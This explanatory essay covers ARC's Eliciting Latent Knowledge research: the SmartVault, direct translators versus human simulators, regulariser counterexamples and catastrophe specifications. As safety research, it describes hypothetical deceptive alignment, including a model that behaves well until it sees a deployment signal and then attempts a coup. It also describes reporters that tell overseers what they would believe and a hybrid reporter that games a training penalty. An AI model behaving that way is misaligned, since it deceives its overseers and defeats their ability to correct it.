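# Eliciting latent knowledge, and using it to train AI models never to take catastrophic actions

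## Background: the guarded diamond and the proposal in outline

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including things that the people overseeing it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, posed the problem under that name in December 2021. "Latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. People can already check an AI's answers about things they can see for themselves, so ELK is mainly of interest for questions where they can't, such as whether a new chemical is safe or whether a plan of ten thousand steps has a terrible outcome.

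A solution to ELK could help with training as well as with getting good answers. If a model honestly reported what its own plans would lead to, people could use those reports to define which plans count as catastrophic, then train the model until it never produced one. Even if ELK were solved, how well this would work is a harder question than it first appears.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has a huge number of sensors and actuators, which combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate. The owner can watch the room through a camera, and an AI system runs everything else.

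That system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A second model scores the forecast footage as a human rater would. A search procedure tries many action sequences in this way and picks one whose forecast footage scores well, which the vault then carries out. This process doesn't require anyone to understand the actions, and the more elaborate ones are too complex for anyone to understand.

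The predictor and the scorer are both trained models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer writes by hand. The training procedure runs the program on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this difference, called the loss. The predictor's desired output is the footage that actually followed, and the scorer's is the verdict a human gave after watching, so neither loss includes a term for where the diamond really is.

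Suppose the search finds a sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or makes the camera show a false picture. The forecast footage shows what looks like a diamond on its pedestal. The scorer rates the plan highly because a human who saw only the footage would do so, and the vault carries it out. No component has malfunctioned, since the forecast and the estimate of the human's rating were both accurate.

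The blog Astral Codex Ten tells a simpler version of the story, without the search. People watch simulated robberies and press a reward lever if they see the diamond at the end, or a punishment lever if it is gone. One thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens and escapes with the real one. The raters press the reward lever, and training shifts the AI towards helping thieves tape photos to cameras. The mechanism differs from ARC's, but the same problem arises because training rewards whatever earns a good rating, and the raters can only rate what they see.

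Careful raters would not be enough to solve the problem. A million training runs in which the diamond was safe and the raters correctly said so would fit the rules "keep the diamond safe" and "make people believe the diamond is safe" equally well. We could tell which rule the model had learned only from its behaviour on inputs unlike the training examples, which researchers call its generalisation. The blog gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting strawberries in a metal bucket. If strawberries were the only red things in training and the bucket gave off the brightest glint, the robot may have learned to throw red things at light sources. Nobody would notice in the strawberry field, but in a city street the robot might pull off somebody's red nose and throw it at a streetlight.

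Christiano and colleagues think it's worth adding independent sensors, such as more cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that defeats every sensor at once, and they think an arrangement in which the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is dangerous and unstable. People could instead avoid building any system that selects plans they can't follow, but Christiano and colleagues worry that somebody will probably deploy such systems anyway if they turn out to work very well.

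### What the predictor "knows"

Their alternative is to ask the predictor. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to work out what the actions do, and in the bad plan they remove the diamond or interfere with the camera. For example, a plan might slide a printed photograph in front of the lens. If someone later moved a lamp in the room, light would reflect differently off a real diamond than off a print, so a predictor that gets those later frames right most likely represents the print somewhere in its computation.

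Here, "knows" means only this and does not imply awareness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also uses "knowledge" in its common-sense meaning, noting that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of it, and formally represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model of the world. An accurate forecast does not always show knowledge, however. If the fake and the real diamond would produce identical footage for as long as anyone looked, a predictor could forecast correctly by relying on the fact that the picture rarely changes, without ever representing the swap. The case for latent knowledge is strongest when the trick has consequences that the predictor must get right.

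If the predictor knows what happened to the diamond, raters can try to elicit that knowledge by asking whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues stress that such facts are objective and easy to talk about. If the honest answer is no, the raters can reject the plan without learning how the trick worked. Getting the honest answer is difficult because a model trained to report what the predictor represents (a direct translator) and a model trained to say what a human viewer would conclude (a human simulator) can agree on every question that people are able to check.

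### Catastrophes and ordinary errors

The outcomes that motivate the research are far worse than a stolen diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) defines a catastrophic behaviour as one that must never occur in the real world. By this definition, destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

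The definition depends on whether a society can tolerate a low rate of the event, and societies evidently tolerate a low rate of fatal car collisions. People can count the collisions, compare them with those of human drivers, and improve the cars. After the destruction of all life, nobody would be left to improve anything, so a low failure rate is not enough. One fault in a million actions would be excellent for most machines, but a system that takes ten million actions at that rate will commit about ten faults, and even one would be intolerable if it were a catastrophe.

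*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) makes the same distinction between settings where no single action is catastrophic, so the aim is good average performance, and settings where one action could be, so the aim is to avoid the worst case. Ordinary training is much better suited to the first aim because it lowers the average loss over a set of examples, and a failure that never appears in those examples adds nothing to that average.

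### The model, the specification and the inputs

In ARC's notation, M is the AI system in training, which turns an input x into an action M(x). In ARC's 2024 scenario, M is a powerful engineering assistant, x is a description of a project, and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests. The fear is that for some x the suggested action would create a doomsday device. The same notation describes the SmartVault if M is the whole system, x is the situation on camera, and M(x) is the sequence of actions that the search selects.

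C is the catastrophe specification, a rule that returns 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. A program that approximates the rule is a catastrophe detector. Some actions are catastrophic only in certain situations. For example, opening the vault door is fine when the owner is standing outside but disastrous when a thief is. In such cases, ARC lets C depend on the input x as well as the action, but still writes C(M(x)) for short.

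D is the input distribution, which gives the probability that each input reaches the model. ARC wants to estimate and reduce the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

That probability depends on D as well as M. Suppose the vault's AI selects a plan that loses the diamond on every foggy night and no others, and the training data contain no fog. The probability of catastrophe is then zero over the training inputs. But if one night in 200 is foggy at the vault, the probability in use is 1 in 200, and the owner can expect to lose a diamond nearly twice a year.

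The fog is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs an AI receives in training and those it receives in use. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI answers questions about the weather using a station's reports, but the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A capable AI that learned of the fault would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the station's other measurements. An AI that had only learned to copy the gauge would keep reporting no wind, even in a gale.

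A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes such a model as reasoning internally about its training objective and no longer doing what its operators want once it detects clues that it has left the training environment. In the essay *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher recounts an old example of Christiano's in which the clue is the prime factorisation of RSA-2048, a number too large for present computers to factor. The AI behaves nicely until it sees the correct factors, and then attempts a coup.

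A test that uses only training inputs fails in both the fog example and Christiano's factoring example. Fog was missing from the training set by bad luck, and a more varied set might have included it. In Christiano's example, however, the model's policy depends on a signal the trainers cannot produce, so adding variety would not help.

### The proposal in four steps

ARC's overview of its research names two central problems. One is ELK, and the other is what it calls alignment robustness, which means that a system goes on trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those of its training. A proposal to use the answer to the first against the second goes like this:

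1. Solve ELK, so that a model reports what it represents as true about the consequences of an action, even where no human could check the report.
2. Use the honest answers to define C. For the vault, C would return 1 for any action sequence after which the honest answer to "is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no.
3. Train M so that C(M(x)) is never 1, while M stays useful. (An engineering assistant that declines every project would satisfy C and help nobody.)
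4. Deploy M.

The proposal is attractive because the deployed model would no longer produce catastrophic actions, so safety would not depend on someone stopping each one. ARC's 2024 scenario assumes that running C on every output of the deployed model would cost too much.

Nobody has yet solved any of the four steps. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on ELK within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look at how a model arrives at its answers, or methods that usually work. The next three sections explain what solving ELK requires, why correct answers in training aren't enough to solve it,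 and how much latent knowledge current methods recover from real models.

The two sections after those discuss how to define C, first by turning honest answers into a specification and then by telling a safe action from one made to look safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in 2024 that it did not know how to build a detector with the properties it needed. It had not prioritized the problem because it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating how often a model violates a specification than at finding a good specification. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by an ARC researcher speaking only for himself, calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

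ARC considers the third step, training M, the more doubtful one, so solving ELK might not be enough for the proposal to work. A specification defines which actions are forbidden, but it doesn't help trainers find the inputs that lead to those actions or correct failures that never occur during training. Three sections address this problem. They cover how training compares with detection at runtime, estimates of catastrophes too rare to sample, and training against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

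D, the input distribution, changes at deployment. *Where did D go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that ARC's results on estimating rare failures all fix this distribution before the estimator runs, so they don't cover anything that behaves differently once deployed. Similarly, a model trained never to trigger C has been shown to avoid it only on inputs that its trainers could sample, construct or describe. The comparison with runtime detection and the discussion of adversarial inputs both return to this problem.

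## What the ELK problem asks for

The SmartVault's predictor outputs only video, so it can't answer a question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages. It first infers what is happening in the vault, then turns the result into footage. They attach a second output, called the reporter, which takes the result of the first stage and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter doesn't have to work out what a plan does, since the predictor has already done that, but it has to be trained to put the result into words.

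### The baseline strategy

Nobody can correctly label the cases that matter most, because people who saw only a perfect fake would teach the reporter a false answer. Giving people the model's data may not help either. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its camera feed and laser range readings to a person. The drone uses the laser readings to judge the size and shape of nearby objects, but the person can't make sense of them. Better instruments sometimes reveal a hidden fact, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

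The strategy most people would try first, which Christiano and colleagues call the baseline, trains the reporter only on cases that people can judge. A weak AI operates the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People answer questions about what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The owner then asks about plans that nobody can follow and hopes that the reporter keeps answering honestly.

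There is some reason for this hope, since the most natural way to answer may be to put the predictor's own understanding into words. But a reporter can also match people's answers by imitating people.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

To compare these two possibilities, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people watching both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means using the known values of some nodes to calculate the probabilities of the others.

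Each of the predictor's nodes might represent something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as specific as the voltage on one wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, infers the others, and outputs the predicted later footage. Any tampering that affects the prediction has to be represented somewhere among the inferred nodes.

A person's net might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A direct translator searches these points for the diamond and answers with whichever of the person's options covers that location.

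A human simulator draws the conclusions a person would draw after seeing the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage. It does not use what the predictor inferred about the diamond.

The direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan swaps the diamond for an excellent fake, and the predictor gives the swap a probability of 98%. A viewer can't follow the actions, so she starts from the belief that one plan in 100 swaps the diamond and that only one fake in ten would look right on camera. This footage looks right, so she should give a swap a probability of (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1), or about one in a thousand. If the owner asks how likely it is that the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers 2% and the human simulator answers 99.9%.

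On ordinary footage they agree. The table gives their answers to the question "is the diamond on the pedestal?" for four plans.

| What happens | What the predictor represents | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault locks its door | Diamond present | Diamond present | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | No | No |
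| A thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that looks perfect on camera | Diamond gone | Diamond present | No | Yes |

The baseline strategy trains on every kind of case in the table except the perfect fake, so the owner can't tell from its data which reporter the training has produced. If it has produced the human simulator, he still has a system that gets good ratings for fooling him.

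For Christiano and colleagues, a solution starts with a model that somebody would have trained anyway, with no provision for honesty, and modifies it so that it also answers questions. When asked a question Q, the modified model must give an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′. It must also still do its original job about as well, run about as fast and take a similar amount of computation to train. These limits are there because owners would have a strong reason to buy a dishonest vault AI if the honest one cost a hundred times as much.

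### What ELK leaves out

A model that solved ELK perfectly could still tell the owner something false. If the thief's fake is good enough to fool the predictor too, the predictor represents a diamond on the pedestal and the direct translator answers yes. The answer is wrong, but the reporter has met the requirements of ELK. Friedl and colleagues therefore define honesty and truthfulness separately, and prove conditions under which the two coincide. The weather reporter in their running example has measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not sunshine. If it infers from a warm, dry day that the sun was out, when cloud actually covered the sky all afternoon, the answer "sunny" is honest but false. Because of such cases, their definition of ELK requires the model to be capable as well as honest.

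ELK also asks for more than honesty in conversation. People might call a chatbot honest if it doesn't flatter them and admits its mistakes. A human simulator could pass tests of that kind and still give wrong answers, without aiming to deceive anyone, even when the correct answer is present elsewhere in the same system. Christiano and colleagues see this as a simple obstacle to proposed norms against AI systems deliberately misrepresenting reality. They also think language models may become less comprehensible as they improve, which would make it harder to tell whether a model is stating its own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

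Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its outputs, and in an easy case their work could replace the reporter. They might find a single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, that is active whenever the diamond is in the room, and watch it. But solving ELK doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because a reporter could be as opaque as the predictor and still give the owner the right answer. Studying the internals doesn't remove the difficulty either, since the neuron might stand for "a person would think there is a diamond here". Researchers could perhaps rule that out by checking how the neuron relates to others. Christiano and colleagues warn that in the hard cases, where "diamond" corresponds to an enormously complicated function of the network's internals, researchers could easily invent the structure they are looking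 for.

Finally, an honest reporter doesn't by itself make the system keep the diamond safe. If the owner still scores plans by their footage alone, the search will pick the plan that fakes the footage perfectly, and the reporter will correctly answer that the diamond is gone. Someone has to act on that answer to protect the diamond. Christiano and colleagues accept that training may still produce a deceptively aligned model even if developers build the honest answers into the reward. They think the techniques for solving ELK would probably help there too, because both problems require a way to prefer an honest model over another that scores equally well.

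### Clear cases only

Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with unambiguous answers, and call this version narrow ELK. To show that a method fails, a critic has to describe a model that understands the question but gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing the right one. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a good test case, but a thief replacing its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is gone.

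These cases depend on why things look the way they do. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. An AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields may not think of the chair as a single lasting object, but if nobody touched it, the AI should agree that it's the same chair. If somebody swapped it for a lookalike, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, even if the swap worked by principles that no human understands. The AI doesn't have to explain those principles, as long as it doesn't claim that the chair was left alone.

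In a stranger example, a man called Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number, and the machines cause him to say "7". Narrow ELK allows the AI to put this down to chance, because a human observer had no better explanation. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this by saying that he learned the answer and is reporting it. The AI fails if it gives that explanation when a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would do this.

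Because of this restriction, narrow ELK wouldn't flag manipulation if no step looked wrong to the person being manipulated. For example, somebody might watch a ten-second advertisement, chosen with superhuman skill, and decide five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation by other means, but they admit that it will take much more work to find out whether those are viable.

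In a talk about ELK, Christiano nevertheless argued that solving the straightforward cases would achieve much of what's needed to deploy powerful AI safely. He reasoned that when things are going well, it's easy to say whether people are alive and healthy. If an AI finds that question ambiguous, something has already gone wrong, and people don't need a precise answer to know they should reject the plan. This seems right for theft, murder and camera tampering, but less convincing for slow changes in what people believe and want, such as those caused by the paperclip advertisement.

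### Ontology mismatch

In this field, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. The direct translator has to convert one ontology into another, and *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its work on ELK, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty. When the model's concepts don't line up with human ones, researchers call this an ontology mismatch.

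In the textbook example of a mismatch, people think about the vault in terms of solid objects, while the AI might think in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for building simple tests but don't consider it very likely. An AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or prefers. It could predict what people will say on camera and still have nothing inside it that obviously answers the question "is this man happy?"

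They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher or lower levels of anything. In 2021, they saw some recognisable structures in large language models and many unrecognisable ones. They thought such models might mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't located yet, but also that some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation.

One of their thought experiments gives some reason for hope. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turned the output into video. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch ourselves on video as it ran and look for the parts of the simulation that corresponded to people and tables. The search might take only a few years, and once we found the right correspondence, it might be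 obvious that it was right.

But expecting to recognise the correct correspondence when we see it isn't a training method. Christiano and colleagues want to explain how people would recognise it for any model they might receive. In 2021 they couldn't say whether this problem accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They expected the other main difficulty to come from models that do their own learning or goal-directed search internally, so that the knowledge sits in a second system inside the one the developers trained.

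### Does "what the model knows" have a definite meaning?

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to get one until somebody solves the problem. They offer a set of informal signs instead. Let Z be the fact that the diamond has gone. The case that the model knows Z is strong if all of the following hold:

- Z has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
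- The model can predict how people talk about Z, including in hypothetical cases.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model achieves a lower loss because of it.
- In the case at hand, the model's output scores much better than it would have done if the diamond had still been there.

In the vault example, the feature might be a group of nodes whose values change whenever a plan removes the diamond. If an engineer overwrote those nodes to represent the diamond as present, and the forecast of later footage got worse, that would be good evidence that the predictor had been relying on the fact that the diamond was gone. But a model might show all of the signs and still leave people doubting whether it really knew, so the signs aren't a definition of knowledge.

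Sceptics question whether a model always has latent knowledge to elicit. Friedl and colleagues note that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs at all. The direct translator also depends on functions that turn nodes in the predictor's model into nodes in the human's, and Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't specify precisely what those functions should do or say why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human both forecast well because their models correspond to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's model to reality and then to the human's model. This intuition is less compelling for a predictor made of ten thousand rules of thumb, which might forecast footage very well without any part that corresponds to a diamond.

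Critics of ARC's more recent work have raised the related objection that a computation has infinitely many valid summaries, and nothing inside the model determines which one matters to people. A detector researchers have labelled "diamond" might respond to diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who wrote the labels. Christiano answers that one could define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He has said that this is the philosophically tangled part of the project and that his account is far from complete.

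Christiano and colleagues argue that none of this has to delay research, because every method they know of fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. That is a good reply as long as the task is to reject methods, since a critic needs only one undisputed failure and can choose the case. A claim that a method works for every model is harder to defend, because it also covers cases where it is unclear what the model knew, unless the person making the claim can say precisely where the clear cases end.

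### Methods that work however the model thinks

ARC wants a training strategy that works in the worst case. The strategy has to produce an honest reporter however training shapes the model's thinking, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject it. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples.

The argument about the baseline strategy was one round of this game. The builder proposed training on cases that people can judge, and the breaker described a world in which the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder hoped to get a reporter that was a direct translator there, but the breaker pointed out that training could produce a human simulator instead. The builder may now ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find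 the direct translator after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. Christiano and colleagues hope to find either a strategy that appears to work on paper or a counterexample that defeats every strategy they can think of.

The breaker can't rely on a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana", because ordinary techniques for keeping models simple would probably prevent that. He can, however, assume a simplified model that does all its reasoning in one Bayes net. No real network will do this, and a builder might object that the test is unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues reply that a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about some things some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy real models but fail on a simple one. They expect messiness to make honesty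 harder to train, if it makes any difference.

They want a solution that works even in the worst case, partly because a method that depends on people catching an AI's mistakes may work at human level and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. Working on paper is also quick, since a researcher can rule out many strategies in the time it would take to build and test one. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

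According to Christiano and colleagues, optimists about alignment tended to hold one of two views. Some thought ELK would turn out to be easy in practice, perhaps because reporters trained on easy questions would stay honest. Others thought people could rely on weaker AIs, whose work they could still break into pieces and check, and have those AIs help solve the rest of the problem. Either view could be right, and the game can't refute them, because the breaker wins by showing that a strategy fails on some possible model, which may be one that nobody ever trains. ARC would therefore still use several of the defeated ideas in an emergency. Given a powerful AI and little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would use those ideas to train many different reporters, and would treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

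### The dispute in 2026

In 2021 ARC described worst-case ELK as its plan A. When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, he presented its work as the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional methods break down. He estimated a 20 to 30% chance that they will do so before AI is broadly superhuman. He worries that the conventional methods could all fail together. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details, and might also become too clever for people to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Even if researchers detected the problem, they might have no good response.

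ARC's approach has also changed since 2021. It now wants to find mechanistic explanations of how trained networks produce their behaviour, use them to predict what a model will do on new inputs, and build those predictions into the training loss. To show what is missing, Christiano uses the example of the language model GPT-5.6. Anyone can measure how many random maths problems it solves, but nobody can calculate that rate by analysing how the model works.

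The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks the work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

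One critic asked how present methods could "scale" when, by Christiano's own account, present models aren't aligned with what people intend. The critic argued that most of what developers call alignment is more reinforcement learning in settings loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no method now in use has a serious chance of working on much stronger systems. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He also conceded that he thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that people will still lose control because they apply them badly, and he called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

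If failures will mostly come from careless use of adequate methods, a researcher might do more good by improving how companies apply them than by searching for a method that works on every conceivable model, as the worst-case standard requires. The standard is useful if even careful use of the available methods would not be enough. Christiano argues for ARC's approach on the grounds that it would probably still work in that case, whereas the alternatives depend on models generalising well in response to adjustments that are feasible for developers to make.

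Another critic asked how the plan would cope with AI systems that keep learning after deployment, when their weights no longer stay fixed, and suspected that it also needs a way to tell whether a model's short-term behaviour will lead to catastrophe in the long run. In answering other questions, Christiano said he doesn't expect an explanation ever to yield the statement "this model is trying to take over". He expects it to help people estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. It wouldn't jump if the AI could take over in a way that no investigation would notice. People could ask about a more drastic investigation, such as one that starts by shutting down every AI, but Christiano considers even that far from foolproof. To cover that case, researchers would have to find a way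 to ask about the causes of what people observe, not only about the observations.

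## Why correct answers in training do not guarantee honesty later

A direct translator and a human simulator get the same loss if people label every training case correctly. Christiano and colleagues tried to make training favour the direct translator by collecting data on which the human simulator would be wrong, and by penalising features of the simulator's internal workings. For each strategy they considered, they could describe a case in which it would fail, although some of these cases need rather special assumptions.

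### Better-informed evaluators

A human simulator copies the people who label the data, so one remedy is to get labels from people who know more. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand and try to fool others who watch the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and builds a trick around one of them. An observer checks for three different flaws, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is working. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, but a direct translator gets it right unless the trick also fooled the predictor.

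However, the trick still uses ideas that a person could have. A reporter could simulate a much more patient observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It would then be wrong only about tricks that the predictor also missed, and the direct translator would be wrong about those too. Later, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The patient observer wouldn't think to check for that, so the reporter wouldn't mention it.

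AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. Several proposals would train such assistants only on tasks that people can break into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants honestly explain everything they discover. The assistants might still need too much computation. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights, while people learn through arguments and experiments, which could take far more computation to automate. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK can use only slightly more computation than the original model, so the assistants might reach that limit before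 people caught up with the predictor. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people possible within that limit would then pass every test.

Imitative generalisation, a more speculative proposal, would search directly for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions. In the worst case, the best model has no part that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well but couldn't label anything except the footage.

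### Penalties on the reporter

Since better data didn't guarantee an honest reporter, Christiano and colleagues turned to regularisers, which are penalties that trainers add to the loss for an unwanted property, such as large size. When two reporters answer equally well, training produces the one with the smaller penalty.

A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. But the translation may grow as the predictor gets larger, while the model of a person stays the same size. A reporter can easily count the people in a room if the predictor represents solid objects, but this is harder if the predictor represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. With enough levels between the predictor's concepts and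 human ones, the translation could become longer than the model of the person. Training a separate reporter for each question makes each translation shorter, but a large enough predictor would still make it too long.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time. A human simulator has to work through a person's chain of inference to answer even one question, whereas a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty helps only if the inferences in the training set are hard. If they're easy, the simulator needs a small, fixed amount of time regardless of the predictor's size. If they're as hard as reading an encrypted message without the key, the translator could fail too. The trainers would need questions that take a simulator a long time but that a translator can answer from what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues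 couldn't rule out that someone might find such questions.

Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for working with too many different predictors. A translator might locate the diamond by checking whether its predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and it would produce gibberish if attached to a predictor with a different layout. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with many predictors. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by containing a description of its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever it was attached to another one. This would make the reporter longer, though perhaps not by much. A predictor that simulates physics may have a vast number of atoms that all obey a few laws, and such a predictor takes very little space to describe even when translating from it takes a great deal.

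### How a dishonest reporter can get the better score

Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor computes the later footage last, so a reporter that relies on that footage looks suspicious. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears hours later. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator also needs the predictor to work out whether the tear will show. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it depends on. They could also penalise the reporter's own computation, so that it can't avoid the first penalty by redoing the prediction from the raw inputs.

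An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the predictor predicts a night's events in ten steps, and the reporter loses one point for each step it waits before answering. On nine training nights out of ten, the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond by step 4. On the tenth, a man is digging outside the vault. By step 3, the predictor has established that nothing unusual will appear on camera whatever he does, but it takes until step 8 to establish that he is only repairing a pipe. The diamond is safe, and the people who watch the footage correctly say so.

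A plain human simulator needs all the footage, so it loses ten points every night. The direct translator loses four points on an ordinary night and eight on the night with the digging, an average of 4.4, so the penalty strongly favours the translator.

A hybrid reporter answers as soon as it can work out either where the diamond will be or where a viewer will think it is. On the night with the digging, it answers after three steps. Looking for both kinds of evidence takes extra work, which lowers its score by perhaps 0.1 points a night.

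| Reporter | Penalty on an ordinary night | Penalty on the night with digging | Average penalty | Wrong answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0 |

Training favours the hybrid. Months later, a skilled robber hacks the camera at step 2 so it will show the diamond whatever happens. He takes the diamond at step 6, once he is sure nobody will notice. At step 2 the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will take the diamond, but it has computed what a viewer will believe. The hybrid immediately answers that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator waits until step 6 and answers that it's gone.

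Every training label in this example was correct. The hybrid won because working out what a viewer would believe sometimes took less time than working out the fact, and this shortcut never gave a wrong answer in training. Without the nights of digging, the hybrid would average 4.1 and the translator 4.0, so the translator would win. But to rely on this, the owner would have to recognise and remove every training case in which the shortcut saved enough time to be worthwhile.

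So far the trainers have judged each answer separately. They could also compare answers across many nights and penalise inconsistencies. For example, tampering might be obvious on one night and invisible on another, even though the actions and footage are nearly identical. If the reporter mentions tampering only on the obvious night, it's probably simulating a person. To avoid detection, a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible situations, and translating honestly might be less work.

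Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They also think a reporter could sometimes find a way to cheat quickly, since the consistency checks depend mostly on how people reason and needn't become harder as the predictor grows. But they consider this argument far from conclusive. By the end of their search, they were no longer sure that ELK had any fundamental difficulty, rather than many technical difficulties with particular methods. Christiano gave a 25% chance of a major advance within a year.

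### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to propose solutions. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, called ELK unsolved in the worst case but noted that the failures ARC had described might never come up in practice. The first round covered 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end of the contest in February 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000 (*ELK prize results*).

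To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then looked for new counterexamples and found them for all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

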